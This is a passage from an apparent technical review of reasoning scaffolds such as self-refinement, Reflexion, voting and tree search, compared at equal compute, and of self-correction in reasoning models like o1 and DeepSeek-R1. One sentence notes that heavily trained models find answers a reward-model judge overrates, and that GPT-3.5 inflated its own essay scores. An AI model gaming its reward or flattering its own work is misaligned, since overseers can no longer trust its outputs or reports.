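Mirzaei ran the same kind of comparison as Wang, Jain and colleagues, but with error margins. The experiment used Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Mirzaei tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, for a total of 36 comparisons across the two question sets. No method had access to the correct answers.

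Mirzaei compared each method with a vote that generated the same number of tokens, counting every critique and reflection. Both answered the same questions, and comparing their results question by question reduces the effect of some questions being harder than others.

The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of a vote at the same cost, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark:

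| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, three rounds | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Forced Reflexion, three rounds | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best of 8, chosen by the model | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |
| Standard Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
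| Planning before solving | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| One greedy chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

No method was reliably better than voting, and ten results were reliably worse. All ten came from Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or best-of-8, in which the model judges or rewrites its own work. After a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons, only the gaps of 14.1 and 10.1 points remained significant. With 150 questions, the experiment could usually detect differences of about five or six points, so it does not rule out small benefits from some methods.

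Self-Refine scored lower than the vote mainly because its extra tokens did not improve its accuracy. In five of the six settings, it was exactly as accurate as one greedy chain. With the 7B model on MATH-500, for example, both scored 66.7%, but Self-Refine generated 2,627 tokens per question, while the single chain generated 543. With the larger number of tokens, a vote would have scored 73.0%.

Standard Reflexion has the model check its own answer and retries only if the answer fails. The 1.5B model's first answer passed this check on all 300 questions, so Reflexion never retried. Its small advantage in the table is therefore the advantage of a single chain of thought over a sample that used the same amount of compute. For this reason, Mirzaei added the forced version, which always reflects and retries three times.

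The 3B model had the opposite problem on MATH-500. It approved its first answer on only 31% of questions, although a single greedy chain was right on 61%. If its first attempts were equally accurate, it rejected at least about half of its right answers. Mirzaei recommends reporting how often the model retries in any test of a method like this, since the final score does not show it.

Some results depend on a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off long MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer. A vote can still succeed when some of its samples are cut off, while a method that returns one solution gets no credit if that solution is cut off. Mirzaei repeated the comparisons on the questions where every method had produced a readable answer. These questions tend to be shorter and easier. With the 7B model, best-of-8 moved from 2.4 points below the vote to 2.7 points above it, a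 statistically significant gain, and Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points. The evidence that Self-Refine and forced Reflexion do not beat voting is therefore stronger than the evidence that no method does.

### Choosing and counting on the same samples

An equal-cost comparison still sets one complete procedure against another. Mirzaei isolated the judging step by taking the eight solutions from best-of-8 and counting their answers instead of asking the model to choose. The solutions were identical, so only the final step differed:

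| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Most common answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Choosing was significantly worse than counting with the two smaller models and about equal with the largest. The 1.5B model picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, so much of its choice was unrelated to the solutions' content.

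The gap closed mostly because the larger model disagreed with the majority less often. On MATH-500, the model's choice differed from the most common answer on 55 questions at 1.5B and on 24 at 7B. When they differed and exactly one was right, the majority answer was still usually the correct one. Mirzaei predicts from this that letting the model choose will approach majority voting as models grow but not overtake it, unless models become better at judging when to overrule the vote. The evidence at 7B is very limited, though, because the reported percentages imply only 11 disagreements across both benchmarks in which exactly one answer was right, and the model was right in three of them.

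### A result in favour of refinement

A month after Mirzaei's paper, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues reported in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) that revising solutions works better than sampling more of them. In their method, the model writes eight solutions and refines each one over four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight refined answers decides the final one.

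They compared this with a vote over eight unrefined solutions, on MATH-500 and four other sets of competition mathematics:

| Model | Vote, average of five sets | Refinement, average of five sets | Vote, MATH-500 | Refinement, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% | 59.2% | 65.8% |
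| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 24.9% | 49.8% | 56.2% |

Refinement also averaged 1.6 to 10.7 points higher than using a trained reward model to choose among the eight solutions. Some of the individual sets are very small. The two AIME competition sets have 30 questions each, so one question changes the score by 3.3 points.

The vote took eight calls per question, while refinement took 104. Eight of those produced first solutions, and each solution then took three calls in each of four rounds. Bilal and colleagues reported how much more computation refinement used than a greedy answer and than the vote. If eight samples take eight times as much computation as one greedy answer, those figures imply that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as the vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21 to 34 times as much for the other models. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not scale the vote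 up to the same computation budget.

Bilal and colleagues expected refinement to win because extra samples soon become repetitive. On the 2024 AIME questions, they grouped solutions by similarity and found an average of about 1.2 groups among two samples and only 2.5 among 32. Mirzaei's curves suggest that voting has a limit. For the 7B model on MATH-500, going from about 8 to 16 samples raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. So a vote with six times the budget might still have fallen short of the 81.6% that refinement reached with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Bilal and colleagues did not test this.

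### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Mirzaei | Bilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model revises | One solution, three times | Eight solutions, four times each, followed by a vote |
| Baseline | A vote that costs the same | A vote over eight samples |
| Measure of cost | Tokens generated | Arithmetic operations on input and output |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one greedy answer on MATH-500 | 47.3% | 26.2% |

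Mirzaei tested revision as a replacement for voting, and Bilal and colleagues tested it as an addition, so both results can be true. Revising a single solution may be a worse use of tokens than voting, while revising all the solutions before a vote may still help when more tokens are available. Bilal and colleagues found that individual corrections were unreliable and sometimes did more harm than good on average, but that the final vote limited the damage.

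The paper's worked example is a geometry problem whose answer is 28 degrees. One of the eight solutions had reached 28 when the model criticised its reasoning. The critique proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The model rewrote the solution without using this equation and got 28 again. Another solution was right in the second and third rounds but wrong in the fourth. Five of the eight solutions ended with 28, so the vote gave the right answer.

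Much of the largest gain probably comes from low starting scores. Refinement raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 58.0% on MATH-500, twice the score of the vote. In Mirzaei's experiment, the instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 55.8% with a plain vote over 16 samples. The two experiments used different prompts and selections of questions, but the comparison suggests that Bilal and colleagues' first solutions were far below what a model of this size can do. They may have used the version without instruction tuning, which is more likely to ramble or omit a clear final answer. If so, later calls could have corrected the format as well as the mathematics.

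Critiques contributed little to that gain. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and only had the 1.5B model rewrite its solutions, it still scored 55.6%, keeping 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained over the vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the critique added 1.2 points on MATH-500.

The prompts may also have contributed. Mirzaei prompted the model for "an improved solution" at each revision, which could encourage needless changes. In Bilal and colleagues' method, the model could leave a solution unchanged if the critique confirmed that it was correct. Neither experiment varied this wording, so its effect is unknown.

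To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run both methods on the same model and increase the number of votes until the costs match. Some papers match costs when they introduce a method. *ODSA* (2026) sets the number of samples and revision rounds for its baselines so that each costs as much per problem as the new method. *ReflexGrad* (2025) gives Self-Refine, Tree of Thoughts and LATS matched budgets in ALFWorld.

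### Larger models, latency and open-ended tasks

Neither Mirzaei nor Bilal and colleagues tested a model with more than about 8 billion weights. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, used Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted both input and output tokens. The model ran as an agent with Wikipedia search for HotpotQA and FEVER and a calculator for GSM8K. In FEVER, the model must judge whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

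Each cell gives the accuracy and the average number of tokens per question:

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| One attempt, then one revision | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
| Vote over three attempts | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
| Three attempts, combined by the model | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
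| Reflexion, stopped by the answer key | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

On GSM8K, a single revision scored higher than the vote at less than half the cost, contrary to Mirzaei's result with smaller models. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash's starting score of 75.7% is low, below even the 79.8% that Parashar and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The agent format may have lost some right answers that the revision then recovered.

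Reflexion led on the two search tasks, but it used the answer key, which makes both its accuracy and its cost look better than they would be in practice. On FEVER, an agent that is told when it is wrong could try the three verdicts in turn. Voting gained little there for its cost. Simhadri suggests that repeated attempts tend to retrieve the same evidence and make the same mistakes, while each one adds the cost of a full set of searches.

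Methods that reread earlier work generally compare worse when input tokens are counted. Mirzaei reconstructed the input for best-of-8, whose final prompt contains all eight solutions. Including that input increased best-of-8's largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Self-Refine and Reflexion also reread their earlier drafts, but Mirzaei had not stored the data needed to count their input tokens.

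None of these comparisons matched methods by waiting time. With enough hardware, 16 samples can run at the same time and take only as long as the slowest one. Three rounds of Self-Refine need seven calls in sequence, and Bilal and colleagues' method needs 13, although it can process the eight solutions in parallel. Tree searches can take far longer. In Kapoor and colleagues' test with the June 2023 models, LATS on GPT-3.5 had not finished one HumanEval problem after five hours.

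Majority voting can't serve as the baseline for open-ended writing, because essays can't be tallied like short answers. Mirzaei suggests that self-criticism may do better on such tasks, since voting is its strongest competitor elsewhere. An alternative baseline is to generate several drafts and have a judge choose one. In the closest test from the original Self-Refine experiments, readers preferred Self-Refine's output to four initial samples from ChatGPT, but the full loop takes up to nine calls, compared with four for the samples.

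## Models trained to reason and what scaffolds add to them

Most of the experiments so far used models that write one forward chain of reasoning. The scaffold then repeats that chain, has a model criticise it, or replaces it with a search. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to try alternatives, check their steps and start again within a single chain of thought. A scaffold that adds another review may repeat work these models did before answering. How much a scaffold still adds depends on what the model already does within its chain.

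### Training on searches that include mistakes

Most training text leaves out the wrong turns that came before the finished work. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could learn to search by training on searches that include their dead ends. It used Countdown, a generalisation of the Game of 24 in which the player combines four numbers to reach a given target. With six possible pairs of numbers and four operations, a solver has 24 possible first moves, then 12, then 4.

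The researchers set up 12 search strategies, variants of breadth-first and depth-first search with two simple heuristics, and recorded 500,000 searches as text. Only about 57% of them reached the target. They then trained two small models from scratch, each with 250 million weights, one on the full searches and the other on the shortest correct solution to each puzzle.

On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, even though the search-trained model had seen only 285,000 correct solutions and the other had seen 500,000. The search-trained model still made about two arithmetic errors per search. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further, either by rewarding correct and short searches or by having it learn from its own successes. The improved models solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved puzzles,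 including some that none of the original search programs had solved.

This evidence comes from one game, and the search programs that supplied the training data were still slightly more accurate on average than the model that first learned from them. It does show that a model can store the skill of searching in its weights. In Tree of Thoughts, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, a fixed program steers the search, so the model never gets better at searching. Algorithm of Thoughts had already used worked examples to get GPT-4 to write out a search in a single text, but those examples also fix the procedure, whereas a trained model can depart from its examples. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model learned from depth-first searches and then went through a round of reinforcement learning. Afterward it made a different number of mistakes per puzzle than those searches did, which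 suggests that it had changed its strategy.

### One search as a text and as a tree

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small Countdown puzzle in this format. The task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. In shortened form, the search reads:

```
Numbers: 2, 3, 5. Target: 10.
Try 2 × 5 = 10. Left: 3, 10.
    3 + 10 = 13. Wrong.
    10 − 3 = 7. Wrong.
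Back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 × 3 = 6. Left: 5, 6.
    5 + 6 = 11. Wrong.
    6 − 5 = 1. Wrong.
Back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 + 3 = 5. Left: 5, 5.
    5 + 5 = 10. Solved.
```

The first branch is tempting because 2 × 5 is already 10, but it leaves the 3 unused. The same search drawn as a tree has nine states:

```
2, 3, 5
├── 2 × 5, leaves 3, 10
│   ├── 13  wrong
│   └── 7   wrong
├── 2 × 3, leaves 5, 6
│   ├── 11  wrong
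│   └── 1   wrong
└── 2 + 3, leaves 5, 5
    └── 10  solved
```

Both versions visit the same states. They differ in how the work is divided between the model and the program:

| | Written into one chain | Run by Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the next branch | Made by the model | Made by a fixed rule |
| Record of where to return | In the text, which the model has to copy correctly | In the program's memory |
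| Material in view at each step | Every earlier branch | In the Game of 24, only the numbers left |
| Requests to the model | One | Usually several for each state that it expands |

The single chain uses fewer tokens because it doesn't resend a prompt with worked examples for every state. The model can also use results from one branch when choosing the next. But no program guarantees that the model returns to the right state, and dead ends stay in the context for the rest of the search.

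### Rewarding correct answers

Countdown models learned from searches written by a program. Nobody has such a program for mathematics in general, so developers of reasoning models had to produce the searching behaviour another way. OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) and attributed its ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt per problem, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The announcement does not explain the training in detail.

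The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published that January. It first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from an ordinary language model and giving it no examples of good reasoning. Each step of the training works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question.
2. A program gives each solution a reward for a correct final answer, checked against a key or a set of test cases, and a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places.
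3. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with those of the other 15.
4. It changes the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can move in one step.

If $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, the comparison in step 3 is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

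Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all have the right format. Counting only the reward for correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model can sometimes solve.

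This reward has no term for checking or backtracking. Solutions that included them were presumably right more often, so both behaviors became more common. During training, the chains grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's best-known example is an intermediate version of the model working on the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. After some algebra, it wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and returned to the original equation. The algebra the paper prints before this point is correct, and the second attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did. The example therefore shows a model rechecking its work, but not necessarily correcting a mistake.

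Reinforcement learning may have made this behaviour more frequent instead of creating it. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in the original model's training data already included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Reflexion's HotpotQA agent used the answer key on the test questions, whereas DeepSeek used answer keys on practice questions to train a model that then answered new questions without them. Training still requires a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek avoided using trained reward models to judge reasoning tasks because a language model under heavy training tends to find answers that such a judge overrates. GPT-3.5 similarly inflated its own essay scores in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

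DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, was trained further on readable examples and general tasks, and scored 79.8% on the same competition.

### What second thoughts inside a chain achieve

Long reasoning chains full of "wait" look like Self-Refine carried out inside the model. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often these second thoughts change anything. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each line where a chain reached a possible answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The researchers counted all text after the first possible answer as reflection.

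More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Part of the 90% follows from the models' high accuracy, since a right answer leaves nothing to correct. The measurement also starts only at the first candidate answer, so if a model drops a failing approach for another before reaching any answer, that counts as part of the first try. The finding is strong evidence that reviewing a finished answer achieves little, but it doesn't show that backtracking is useless.

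A second experiment helps explain why training on reflective chains nevertheless improves a model. Kang and colleagues took chains in which a correct answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of them, cut off after the first through the sixth candidate answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each version, keeping total tokens equal. The models trained on the longest chains scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suspect that a chain with several reflections teaches the model several routes to the same solution.

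More reflection can also do harm. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers often have longer reasoning chains than right ones, and that models may keep going because they don't detect that they have already reached the answer. Hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers, so the correlation alone doesn't show that length causes the errors.

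Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested more directly whether the models could recognise a right answer. They inserted the full correct solution to an AIME problem into a model's chain, worded as if the model had just thought of it. The models often went on to write thousands more tokens, doubting the solution or dropping it. In one case, a model accepted the right answer nearly 3,000 tokens later, citing the time it had left. The study covered only three models, two that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output and one with only 1.5 billion weights, so stronger models may do better. The results suggest that when a scaffold puts a good hint in such a model's context, the model may not use it.

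### Recovering from planted errors

A model may make few corrections after its first answer because it already caught its mistakes while working towards that answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this earlier stage in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model planted an error in them, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model then finished the solution without any warning.

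| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, with a planted error | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, with a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 recovered from nearly all the errors. QwQ recovered less often, and its GSM8K score fell to 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't start checking itself after an opening in an unfamiliar style, so its self-correction seems to depend partly on the style of the text.

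The larger ordinary models also recovered from errors in a sizeable share of cases. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to continue a solution that put overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. It corrected the figure to the 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated. This supports the view that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability that models already have.

These errors are easier to catch than a model's own, because many contradict the problem statement and the model would have been unlikely to write them. The experiment shows that DeepSeek-R1 can correct an obvious error without a scaffold, but it gives little evidence about errors the model would judge to be correct.

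### Whether the critic shares the writer's blind spots

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated two reasons why a model that criticises its own draft might miss an error: it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may fail to look for one in its own text. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If the reply already says that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, a model may simply stop there, while it will correct a user who writes the same thing. The blind spot is

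$$B=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K problems it was 97%, so the model almost never corrected an error in its own reply. DeepSeek trained a model with the same base on reasoning chains. That model reached the right answer 69.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 59.9% when it was its own, a blind spot of 13%. Reasoning models generally had small blind spots or none.

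Tsui traced the difference to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while in two collections of reasoning chains it contains 30 to 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 chains from one of those two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error worked even better, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%. This is perhaps the training-free method that needs the least extra compute. But every test item contained an error, so Tsui's test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one in ordinary use.

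The most relevant test for a scaffold used errors that models had made on their own. When Tsui moved these errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a draft as someone else's work therefore helps a model catch a few of its natural mistakes, but it misses most of them whether they appear in its own output or in the user's message. This fits Self-Refine's results on mathematics, where the critic already received the draft as part of a prompt. Reasoning models have less to gain from this change in presentation because they have largely lost the blind spot it removes.

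### Reviewing finished answers over five turns

Lee and colleagues used RefineBench to separate knowing requirements from checking them, and it also tests whether reasoning models improve their answers by reviewing them. They ran 34 models, including 21 reasoning models, on its 1,000 problems, each with a checklist. In the unaided version, the model saw its previous answer and chose whether to revise it or stop. In the guided version, it also learned which checklist items it had missed.

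| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| o1 | 18.5% | 18.3% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1, not a reasoning model | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest unaided gain of any model, at 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 before rounding. Reasoning training helped a little. Of two closely related versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the ordinary one lost 1.6 points over five turns and the reasoning one gained 1.4.

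The guided scores are much higher, but they don't predict what users will get. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so telling a model which item it missed can give away part of the answer. When the models were told about only half the items, they fixed those but still struggled with the rest.

DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens in the turns after its first answer, and expressions of checking and correction became much rarer. By the third turn on one probability problem, it mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was logically consistent. Between the second and third turns, 19.1% of its results changed from right to wrong and 8.1% from wrong to right. These percentages presumably count single checklist items, since the share of complete answers hardly changed. The later reviews resembled the reflections that Kang and colleagues counted within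 reasoning chains, most of which only confirmed the answer.

Lee and colleagues also report, however, that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on the 2024 AIME by revising them, although it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. The AIME is a small test, but the result rules out the claim that reasoning models can never benefit from revision. Gains also varied by field. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to +2.5. A bar-exam essay must cover many separate points, and a second reading may reveal one that the first draft missed.

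Lee and colleagues limited the reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which may have held some of them back on hard problems. With a higher limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on every turn, but its gain from one turn to the next was about as small as before.

### High scores, hidden chains and worked examples

A scaffold cannot add much where a model is already almost always right. DeepSeek-R1 solves 97.3% of MATH-500, so even a perfect reviewer could add only 2.7 points, and by the break-and-fix formula an imperfect one could easily lower the score. A high starting score cannot explain the small gain on RefineBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers were incomplete 70.5% of the time. Its net gain over four revisions equals just 2.6% of those incomplete answers, because the model could not identify what was missing.

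An outer loop may also have too little information to work from. OpenAI shows users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the raw chain. A critic that receives only the final answer cannot tell which steps were uncertain or which alternatives the model rejected, so it has to repeat much of the work. RefineBench likewise passes along the previous answer. This explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it by running the same loop with and without the chain.

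Prompts written for older scaffolds can also lower a reasoning model's performance. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently made the model perform worse, and recommends describing the problem directly. Self-Refine's three prompts and the Game of 24 prompts in Tree of Thoughts all rely on worked examples. If either method is used unchanged with a reasoning model and performance drops, the cause may therefore be the examples rather than criticism or search.

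### Paying for a scaffold or for a better model

Someone with a fixed budget can also skip the scaffold and use a newer model. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025, revised May 2026), Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues report results for both options. They ran ten prompting strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model without reasoning training, and asked 12 other models to answer directly. The six tasks were the Game of 24, HumanEval, HotpotQA, university science problems, the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and writing sonnets that contain three given words.

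They planned 30 runs of each combination, because a single run can rank two systems the wrong way round. On HotpotQA, for example, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs. Scores run from 0 to 1, and costs are averages per question:

| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano, direct answer | 0.13 | $0.0001 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, chain of thought | 0.28 | $0.0003 |
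| GPT-4.1 Nano, self-consistency | 0.23 | $0.0014 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Reflexion | 0.31 | $0.0015 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 0.09 | $0.0021 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 0.41 | $0.0087 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Graph of Thoughts | 0.34 | $0.0099 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, RAP | 0.37 | $0.0107 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, direct answer | 0.45 | $0.0007 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, direct answer | 0.50 | $0.0006 |
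| Gemini 3 Flash, direct answer | 0.76 | $0.0195 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | 0.23 | $0.0281 |

Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4.1 Nano's score from 0.28 to 0.41, a gain well outside the margin of error. It cost 29 times as much as a chain of thought by these figures, or 33 times as much by the less rounded totals elsewhere in the paper. GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher when asked directly, at about a twelfth of the tree search's cost.

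The comparison uses the same tasks and the same unit of cost on both sides. Results exist for only 53 of the 60 combinations of strategy and task, but the paper's percentages for chain of thought and breadth-first search are consistent with 180 runs each, or 30 on each of the six tasks. The cost of GPT-5.4 nano is less certain, because the paper lists an average of 1,367 output tokens at $1.25 per million, which comes to $0.0017 per question instead of the stated $0.0007. At the higher figure, the model would still cost only a fifth as much as the tree search. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the token counts and prices match the stated cost, and it beat the tree search at less than a tenth of the price.

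Better prompts narrowed the gap between the strategies further. When Potatmitis and colleagues clarified the instructions and improved how the program extracted answers, chain of thought rose from 0.28 to 0.40, almost matching the 0.41 that tree search had scored with the original prompts. Tree search rose to 0.51. Self-consistency rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so its original score, lower than that of a single chain, must have come largely from formatting problems. Formatting may also explain part of DeepSeek-R1's surprisingly low score, since it got zero on the sonnets in every run.

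Most of the newer models beat the tree search, but Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.5 Air, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than it when asked directly. Fleet of Agents, which runs several searches at once and shifts effort to the promising ones, brought GPT-4.1 Nano to an accuracy of 0.45 for $0.0065. This matched GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy but not its cost.

Potatmitis and colleagues argue that strategies are not obsolete. In their data, the choice of model limits what can be achieved, while the strategy affects how reliably the model achieves it, so they want developers to design the two together. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they ran every strategy on GPT-4.1 Nano. The results show that a buyer often does better with a newer model than with a scaffold on an old one, but not what Tree of Thoughts would add to GPT-5.4 nano.

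The evidence also doesn't cover today's strongest models. The newest models in ReasonBENCH are the small versions of GPT-5.4, and the most capable ones in RefineBench, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025. The studies of reflection inside reasoning chains used open models, the largest of which was DeepSeek-R1. The flagship models of late 2026 may be better at reviewing their own answers, or may make even fewer errors that need correcting.

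### Parallel attempts, fresh contexts and longer searches

Drawing several independent chains and taking a vote still helps reasoning models. OpenAI and DeepSeek both published figures for this:

| Model and test | One chain | Majority vote | Chains in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 86.7% | 16 |
| o1, GPQA | 77.3% | 78.0% | 64 |
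| GPT-4o, GPQA | 50.6% | 56.1% | 64 |

On the AIME, voting added about 9 points for both reasoning models. Kang and colleagues found that reflection within a chain added only 1.4 to 3.5 points, but they tested different problems, and voting used many times as much compute. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting added less than a point for o1, so most of its wrong answers there must have been the same from one chain to the next. Neither company compared voting with a single longer chain that used the same amount of compute.

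Reasoning models, too, can generate a right answer and fail to pick it. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 chains from o1 for each AIME problem and ranked them with a trained scoring function, accuracy reached 93%. In the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 with extra training was allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when test cases and a trained score were used to choose the submissions, and 156 when they were chosen at random. These selectors needed training or outside tests, so prompting alone cannot provide them.

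Independent attempts help because each starts without the others' mistakes. In RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1 stopped exploring once its earlier answer was in the prompt, and a fresh context would at least avoid that. Tsui suggests passing a model's output to another agent for a similar reason. The low catch rate on natural errors limits what the same model can achieve as a fresh reviewer, so a new attempt at the problem looks more promising than a new review of the old answer. None of these experiments compared the two directly by giving a reasoning model the same number of tokens for each.

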